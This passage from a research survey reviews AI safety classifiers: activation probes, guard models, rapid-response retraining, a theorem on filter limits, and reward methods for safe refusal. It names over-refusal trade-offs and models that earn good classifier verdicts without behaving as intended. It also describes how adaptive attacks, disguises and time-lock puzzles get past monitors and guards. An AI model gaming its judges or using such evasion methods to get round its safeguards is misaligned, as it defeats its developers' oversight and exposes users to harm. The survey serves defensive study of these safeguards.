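The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations from human red-teaming, with every detector set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a classifier about a third of that size. The probe did worse when it used fewer layers. It also flagged more legitimate science questions than the separate classifiers did, a drawback that the flag rate on WildChat does not measure.

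### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a legitimate biology question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.7, because the classifier's negative score, which indicates a harmless prompt, outweighs the probe's positive one.

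Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it, so the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

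| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative compute | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large, but the differences in robustness are uncertain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least as favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. If the newer systems were as vulnerable as the original, a gap that large would occur only about 4% of the time. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attackers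 learn from their failures. The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models.

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first paper's 0.38 percentage points, but that earlier figure was an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, using classifiers for chemical weapons. The 0.073% in the table is the share of real traffic that a rebuilt version of the first paper's design refused, with rules covering a wider range of weapons. The final system refused about a third less than that version, and slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

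### What the probe reveals about recognition

A linear probe only adds up activations with fixed weights, so it can't decode a disguised request by itself. Its success shows that Claude Sonnet 4's activations already contained most of the information needed to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues had similarly found that open models answered some prompts whose internal representations looked harmful.

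The result doesn't show that Claude recognised the harm before it began to answer, because the probe also read the answer. The probe could also have learned partly from signs of evasion, since the classifiers' rules cover coded language.

The probe and the separate classifier also made different mistakes. On the red-teaming conversations, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers helped only a little. The guarded model and the classifier therefore seem to detect partly different signs of harm.

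An earlier Anthropic paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), found a similar benefit. It compared probes with separate classifiers that read only the prompt. The best probes did about as well as a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model. Retraining just the guarded model's last layer did about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much. Adding a first stage that used little compute sometimes made the system slightly more accurate than its strongest classifier alone, because this stage screened out more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

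Those tests used attacks developed against other systems, so nobody had tried to fool the probes. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its answers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives a counterexample, a middle-layer probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had altered. Even the highest-scoring altered prompt was well below the threshold. Human attackers had little success against Anthropic's production probe, which reads every layer. But they were attacking it together with a second classifier, so their results do not show how hard the probe alone is to fool.

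Probes can also flag harmless prompts that contain alarming language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four open models using XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. The probes ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the best classifier that used only the words, so they had clearly learned more than a list of alarming words. But on OR-Bench, a set of prompts written by other researchers, the probes' figure fell to between 67% and 84%, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts.

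Probes can work better when the model is asked to classify the input before its activations are read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to do this after the input. It improved the ranking of unseen types of attack by up to about 4 percentage points, while an instruction merely to pay attention helped little. The activations seem to contain clearer information about harm when the model has been asked to make a judgement. The best wording varied with the model and the type of probe.

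### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to classify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Long prompts caused the biggest problem. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful request among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the result. The probe the researchers chose instead calculates a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

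| Result | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The selected probe matched or beat Gemini on the first three kinds of attack but missed twice as many of the new disguises. Relying only on the highest score can also cause false alarms. One probe that used only the highest-scoring token for each of its components caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

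Google DeepMind's cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the remaining prompts to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than sending all of them, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error estimates overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

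Other deployed systems also have two stages, though the first may check for something different. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that Anthropic now also uses a probe followed by a classifier to detect cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5.

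### Open guard models

Developers without their own classifiers can download a guard model. Llama Guard, for example, is a Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to read a conversation alongside a list of harmful categories and label it safe or unsafe. It can check prompts or answers and works with any chat model, because it needs only the text. Other guards are much smaller text classifiers that detect only prompt injections. Attackers can download these models too, and practise attacks on them without anyone noticing.

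Llama Guard misses most jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, and a probe can catch more of both. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared several guards with a probe on 105,000 prompts. At a similar false-alarm rate, the probe caught 31 percentage points more jailbreaks than Llama Guard and 26 points more indirect injections, but 33 points fewer plainly harmful requests.

Two small classifiers for prompt injection failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections, even though it was built to detect injections. It also caught no harmful requests, which neither classifier was built to detect. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which would make it unusable.

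## How well do classifiers handle new attacks, and how fast can they be updated?

Classifiers often do much worse on unfamiliar prompts than on published benchmarks, because they learn features of particular datasets and some have trained on the test prompts. Once developers know about a new attack, they can retrain a classifier to block it in about a day. The update usually blocks close variants of the attack too, but does little against other kinds. A theorem shows that an external filter much faster than the model it guards cannot protect every possible model, but it does not establish how often filters fail in practice.

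### Guard models on newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as corporate security testing. Qwen3Guard 8B, from Alibaba, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones.

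Accuracy exaggerates some of the drops because 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, compared with only ten of the new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns of the table therefore count only harmful prompts. They are estimates based on Young's totals, and the figures for the new prompts are ranges because the study does not report how each guard labelled the ten harmless ones.

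| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47–55% |
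| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |

The three guards that did best on public prompts were much worse at catching new harmful ones. But Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the shortage of harmless conversations in the new set. Young considers Granite Guardian 3.2 the best at generalising because its accuracy fell least, but its accuracy was already low. It caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

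Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove this. The new prompts were also harder. The ten guards together gave wrong verdicts 96.8% of the time on the 28 prompts with a business setting. A person might hesitate over some of these too, since security staff ask similar questions. A better test of memorisation would compare familiar and unfamiliar prompts of equal difficulty.

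### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* comes closer to such a test by evaluating linear probes on 18 datasets in two ways. In the usual test, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In the stricter one, the probe trains on 17 of the datasets and is tested on the remaining one, which it has not seen.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the stricter test lowered the probe's chance of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one from 99.6% to 91.2%. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results on individual datasets were erratic. Without training on InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in that collection, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

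Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe can therefore get many labels right by learning what each dataset looks like, for instance that emails in a certain format are always harmless. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time, so they contain enough information for this. Seven standard techniques for reducing such shortcuts failed to close the gap. Removing the most suspicious features also made almost no difference, so it is unclear how much of the gap these shortcuts cause.

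Guards that judge answers can learn shortcuts too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that in two training sets, answers containing refusal phrases were almost always labelled "unharmful". Guards from several families had learned this association, and refusal phrases in a harmful answer could make the guards judge it unharmful.

Such shortcuts go beyond memorised wording. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that rewording instructions in English changed general-purpose guards' verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo change did. Translating the instructions had a larger effect on every guard whose verdicts changed at all. Those guards had apparently learned patterns that hold across English paraphrases but depend partly on the language.

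### How test prompts leak into training data

Developers often train guards on many public collections of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and these may include a benchmark's test prompts. A guard can memorise the labels of test prompts it was trained on, so its benchmark score no longer shows how well it would handle new prompts.

*Baszta* (2026) documents a leak of this kind in a Polish safety classifier. Its training data contained 899 of the 900 test prompts in a benchmark called PL-Guard, and its F1 score for detecting unsafe prompts there was 0.997. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, and a perfect classifier scores 1:

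F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The training data also contained 765 of the 900 disguised prompts, so the classifier's apparent immunity to disguises may reflect memorisation too. On four benchmarks without exact matches in the training data, the classifier scored between 0.56 and 0.67. Those benchmarks differ in difficulty and in what they count as harmful, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the near-perfect score does not measure how well the classifier handles new prompts.

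Some leaks have a smaller effect. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a guard's training data overlapped with 21.3% of the test prompts in one benchmark and 27.1% in another. Removing the overlapping prompts changed F1 by no more than 0.017 on most benchmarks. However, searches for matching text can miss paraphrases and other near-duplicates.

A classifier that fails on new prompts hasn't necessarily memorised its training data. *GuardNet* (2026) finds that ProtectAI's classifier had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on prompts from JailbreakBench, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI built the classifier to detect prompt injections, so it would probably have failed on JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests even if it had memorised nothing.

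### Rapid response

If a guard cannot recognise every new attack in advance, its developer can try to update it quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested several ways of doing this. The most effective had four steps:

1. The developer observes at least one successful example of a new jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the example's strategy and makes 1,000 attempts to apply it to other harmful requests.
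3. The developer fine-tunes the guard on the original example, the generated variants and ordinary harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

The variants use the same strategy for different requests, which should help the guard learn the strategy and not just the topic of one example. Attacks succeeded an average of 12% of the time after an update without the variants, and about 1.3% of the time after an update with them.

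The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Llama Guard 2 screening the prompts. After the guard had trained on one example of each strategy and its variants, the success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for modified versions of them. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3% in a modified one.

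Automatically written text-matching rules also worked well against the original strategies but did much worse against the modified ones. The retrained guard had therefore learned something more general than specific strings. But the modified attacks were versions of the six known strategies, so the smaller reduction does not show how the guard would handle a new strategy.

Refusals of ordinary prompts hardly rose. The increase may be slightly larger on prompts from other sources, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat.

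Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works best when misuse requires many exchanges, because the developer can then intervene before much harm is done. It protects less when a single answer could cause serious harm, because the first attack has to succeed before anyone can learn from it.

### Updates to a commercial guard

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its guard. Staff confirm a new threat and provide at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations. Half are harmless, and some of these use the same disguise or discuss the same topic as the harmful ones.

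The system keeps every conversation that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and a smaller share of the rest. It then trains a new guard on these and on data kept from earlier updates. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models that write the training data handled poorly.

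The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on six of the threats, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat | Qwen3Guard 8B | Sangfor's original guard | Just before the threat's own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 93.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.2 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 55.4 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
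| Help with gambling | 63.2 | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 86.3 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 77.6 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updating the guard for one threat raised its score on that threat by 11 to 74 points, but raised its score on any other threat by at most 11. The guard did generalise within each kind of attack. For example, the role-play update raised its score from 88.6 to 98.0 on a separately published role-play attack that was not in the training data.

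The updates also made the guard better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The original guard flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, while the updated one flagged under 2% and still caught almost 98% of the harmful ones. For gambling, the detection rate rose from 43% to 99% and the false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 1.5%.

Comparisons with other guards are less informative because Sangfor selected threats that had got past its own guard, and some categories reflect its customers' rules. Another guard may pass a false claim about territory because its developer never meant it to block such claims, rather than because it failed to recognise them.

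Repeated updates can also make a guard worse at detecting older threats. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate specialist for each new threat and leaving the existing specialists unchanged. Sangfor instead retrains its guard on data from every update, and the guard's scores on earlier threats stayed high.

### Noticing a new attack

An update cannot start until a person or an automated monitor notices the attack. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly a detector becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

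The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human ones. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The method worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could usually recognise the next version. It failed on completely new attacks. If the detector labels an attack as harmless, retraining reinforces the error.

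Piet and colleagues looked for such attacks by separating the suspected jailbreak from the request it carried, combining it with other requests known to be harmful, and checking whether a model answered them. This method found some attacks that the retrained detector had missed, but overall it missed more jailbreaks and raised more false alarms than the detector did.

A monitor can also look for prompts unlike anything in the guard's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that does this and then learns from the unfamiliar jailbreaks, usually reaching its best detection rate after two small updates. But when Ming and colleagues tested it, it never flagged the two kinds of misinformation in the table, because the prompts looked like ordinary text.

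Sangfor's monitor compares the meaning of prompts. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers and calculates a novelty score:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten closest training prompts

The monitor selects prompts that score higher than 99% of training prompts score when compared with one another. About 1% of familiar prompts would also exceed this threshold, so staff review only groups of at least 30 similar prompts. The monitor helps find new harmful topics, but Sangfor still relies on its staff to identify new disguises from customer reports, internal testing, research papers and online forums. Human confirmation also makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data.

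Developers can instead search for attacks themselves. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard against an automated attacker that keeps generating new strategies, and reports an average detection rate of 95.0% on nine benchmarks. That rate doesn't measure false alarms, and the guard can learn only from attacks the attacker finds.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Better training data would not help. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computation to unlock. In one type, the solver has to calculate:

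*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes must start with *r* and square it *t* times in a row, taking the remainder each time. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16, while the maker only has to calculate 2⁴. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger *t*.

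An attacker could therefore hide harmful instructions in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have not proved unconditionally.
- The filter uses much less computation than the model.
- The filter cannot read the model's internals while it is in use.
- Harmless prompts vary enough for an attacker to hide a puzzle in one that looks normal.
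- The model solves the puzzle and follows the instructions inside.

The last assumption limits what the theorem shows about real chatbots. Ball and colleagues construct a model that behaves this way. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed artificial, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applies the idea to deployed guards, so the idea has some practical relevance.

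A second theorem shows that a filter that checks the model's answers can also fail, even if it has more computation than the model, when the harm in an answer is hard to detect. This matters less for answers that contain recognisable instructions for making a weapon.

### Limited attackers and filters that read activations

A filter that misses some attacks can still be useful if attackers need a long time to find them. Anthropic's red-teamers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak against one version of its classifiers, and a developer who updates a filter within a day might block some attacks before they spread. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they attacked, including both trained models and filters, but they gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not set out to measure how much effort each attack required. Attackers' limited time is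 therefore a reasonable reply to the theorem, but it gives little reason to trust any particular filter, especially as attackers can automate their searches and share what they find.

A linear probe avoids one of the theorem's assumptions because it reads the guarded model's activations. If the model decodes a hidden request, the probe may be able to detect the result without doing the decoding itself. The theorem does not rule out such probes, because Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's internals.

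Access to activations does not guarantee that a detector will recognise malicious prompts, though. The probes in *When Benchmarks Lie* had this access and still did worse on unfamiliar datasets. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' activation-based detector, on harmful requests with persuasive framing. Llama 3 8B answered 366 requests that both Latent Guard and the separate Llama Guard 3 had passed, Gemma 3 12B answered 411, and Qwen3 8B answered 568. In these cases, Latent Guard had access to the activations of a model that interpreted the request well enough to answer it, but still failed to detect the harm.

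## Can a classifier's verdicts be used to train the model itself?

A classifier that screens prompts or answers leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so the model gets no better at recognising malicious prompts. Developers can also use the classifier's verdicts to train the model, as a reward in reinforcement learning, as a filter on training examples, or as a score for an attacker model and a defender model that train against each other. Models trained with such verdicts resist more harmful requests, including some unfamiliar jailbreaks, sometimes with little extra over-refusal. The main danger is that a model learns to get good verdicts from the classifier without behaving as the developer intended.

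### What a verdict can add

A judge's verdicts can help train a model because the judge often has information that the model lacks when it responds to a user. During training, the judge can be given the finished answer, the developer's written policy, or a label marking the prompt as harmful. The model has to learn to behave well from the prompt alone.

The simplest use of a verdict is to filter training data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 example answers for fine-tuning, 100 of them unsafe. A classifier that removes 80% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones leaves 20 unsafe and 855 safe, so the unsafe share falls from 10% to 2.3%. The remaining 20 are the unsafe answers that this classifier cannot recognise, and fine-tuning will teach the model to imitate them. Such errors could matter a good deal, since *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning as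 a large influence on Gemini's safety.

A reward affects the model differently, because it scores answers the model writes during training and can push the model away from bad ones. Standard RLHF works this way, but its reward model gives one overall score learned from people's choices. The methods below make the judge's standards more explicit.

### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI replaced most human safety labels with a list of rules, after finding that training on people's preferences could produce the wrong behaviour. When ranking answers about self-harm, for instance, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

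The rules rest on short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "refuses", "complies" and "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *wₙφₙ*

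Here each *φ* is a probability and each *w* a weight. Here is an invented example for a request that the model should refuse, with weights of 1.5 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −2 for complying:

| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.25 |
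| Harmful answer | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

The helpfulness reward alone would favour the harmful answer. To choose the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality and minimised this loss over pairs of them:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the other, as it does for every pair in the table. Fitting the roughly 20 weights for each type of response takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the instructions for the model that judges the statements.

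The table compares three versions of a large model. The first two columns of results come from human reviewers. The last comes from automated grading of answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused | Safe answers to unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
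| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Training on human labels produced the safest model, but it refused about one harmless prompt in seven. The rule-trained model was slightly less safe but avoided most of these unnecessary refusals. The WildChat column probably exaggerates the rules' benefit because the grader used the same true-or-false statements as the training. The improvement was smaller under a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, which rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's answers as safe and 95.2% of the rule-trained model's.

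The human labels may have done badly partly because of a fixable gap in the data. In the first attempt, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of examples in which refusing a harmless prompt was rated low. They corrected the data before making the comparison above, but some of the imbalance may have remained.

The largest judge model assessed the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. Models trained with smaller judges were about as safe as those trained with larger ones, but they refused more harmless prompts. A developer who measured only attack success could therefore miss that the judge was poor.

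These results suggest that the trained model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since it gave fewer unsafe answers with hardly any rise in refusals. But much of the recognition came from outside the model, because a moderation classifier helped to find and label the training prompts, and those labels determined whether the rules rewarded refusing or complying. None of the tests used attacks designed against the trained model.

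### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps helpfulness and harm apart throughout training. People rank pairs of answers twice, once for each quality. One model learns a reward *R* for helpfulness, and another learns a cost *C* that is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training then tries to solve a constrained problem:

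maximise the average of *R*, with the average of *C* no higher than a limit *d*

In practice, the chat model maximises a combined score whose weight *λ* changes during training:

average of *R* − *λ* × (average of *C* − *d*)

*λ* rises when answers are too harmful on average, which makes harm count for more, and falls when they are safely below the limit. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With *d* = 0, the answers score 5 − 3*λ* and 1 + 2*λ*, so the refusal scores higher once *λ* exceeds 0.8. The developer sets a limit on harm and does not have to guess *λ* in advance.

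The limit applies to an average, which can hide rare but serious failures. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and the remaining 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the model satisfies a limit of zero. The constraint also depends on the cost model, so it will not catch a malicious prompt if an unfamiliar disguise keeps the measured cost of the answer low.

### Teaching the model the policy

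With rule-based rewards and Safe RLHF, the model never sees the rules and has to infer them from scores on its answers. Training on examples of refusals has the same weakness, because the model has to infer the rules from the examples. According to *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025), numerous studies have found that models trained to refuse directly struggle with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the company's safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering. It has four steps:

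1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model a set of prompts together with the relevant parts of the policy. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer. A judge model that can read the policy filters the results.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model now has to recall the policy by itself.
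4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge scores the model's new answers against the policy.

The judge's verdicts thus affect the model's weights twice, first by selecting examples for fine-tuning and then as the reward in reinforcement learning. No person has to write or label an answer. In experiments that left out parts of the training, *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong tendency to reason about safety, which reinforcement learning then refined.

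OpenAI illustrates the method with a request that a user had encoded and surrounded with instructions to answer without revealing the decoded text. The o1 model decoded the request in its reasoning, identified the user's attempt to trick it, cited the policy on illegal activity, and refused. This is unusually direct evidence of recognition, because the model identified both the hidden request and the attempt to disguise it, but it is a single example that OpenAI selected.

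In broader tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and struck a better balance between resisting them and answering XSTest's harmless prompts. It scored close to the maximum on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests. OpenAI also reports that it generalised well to situations outside the training data. But o1 differs from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison does not show how much the policy text contributed. The matched comparison by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence that reasoning and reinforcement learning help.

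OpenAI later used the method across its o-series of reasoning models, and researchers have since applied it to open models. But a model that reasons about harm does not always refuse. The o1 models, for example, answered harmful questions about the past.

### Unsafe behaviour that survives the training

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied what happens when a small model learns this kind of reasoning from a stronger one. They used seven open reasoning models as teachers and six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as students. Llama Guard 3 filtered the teachers' examples and later supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

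A more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, but weak teachers damaged students' general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student's scores on mathematics and knowledge tests fell by about half after it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students were also inconsistent. The researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, and in many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. Attackers can retry, so getting safe answers most of the time gives limited protection.

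Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to the model's behaviour before safety training. They ran a student model on the same text before and after that training and compared the activations at the last token. The activations were more similar when the answer was unsafe, as if the trained model had fallen back on its old behaviour. The researchers then had the trained student write eight answers and kept the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. After fine-tuning, this reduced attack success by 28% to 35%, relative to the rate for a single answer, on three collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. After reinforcement learning, it reduced attack success by 22% to 48%, so the old behaviour had survived that stage too.

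The selection method needs eight answers for every prompt, and scores on the knowledge test fell by 11%. The safety figures are also less reliable because Llama Guard 3 judged the final tests as well as the training answers. Any harmful answers that it tends to miss would have passed the filter, earned a good reward and then counted as safe.

### Rewarding enough reasoning

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *RAPO* that reasoning models fail against complex jailbreaks because they spend too little of their reasoning on safety. They sorted jailbreaks into three levels of complexity and tested Qwen3 1.7B. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time at the lowest level and 58% at the highest. When the model refused the most complex attacks, safety made up 25% of its reasoning, compared with 6% when it answered them.

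This correlation does not show that more reasoning about safety causes refusals, because a model that has already recognised a harmful request will write more about the harm. The researchers support their explanation with a theorem that when a prompt mixes one harmful idea with *k* harmless ones, the number of safety judgements needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to *k*. However, the theorem relies on a highly simplified model of how reasoning affects an answer.

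Risk-aware preference optimisation (RAPO) trains the model to match its safety reasoning to the prompt. After some fine-tuning on examples that open with a safety analysis, reinforcement learning uses the sum of two scores:

reward = score for the safety reasoning + score for the answer

The first score is 1 if the analysis suits the complexity of the prompt, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it is missing or incoherent. The second is 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. A correct refusal therefore earns a total of 2 after an adequate analysis, but only 1 after a superficial one.

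The table compares RAPO with two other methods of training safe reasoning, using the same data. TARS is Kim and colleagues' method, and IPO corrects unsafe steps in the model's reasoning. The first two columns of results give attack success rates.

| Model and training | SorryBench attacks | WildJailbreak | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, none | 16.6% | 62.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, TARS | 10.6% | 35.3% | 92.0% |
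| Qwen3 8B, IPO | 4.6% | 16.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, RAPO | 2.7% | 7.4% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, none | 31.2% | 68.7% | 96.0% |
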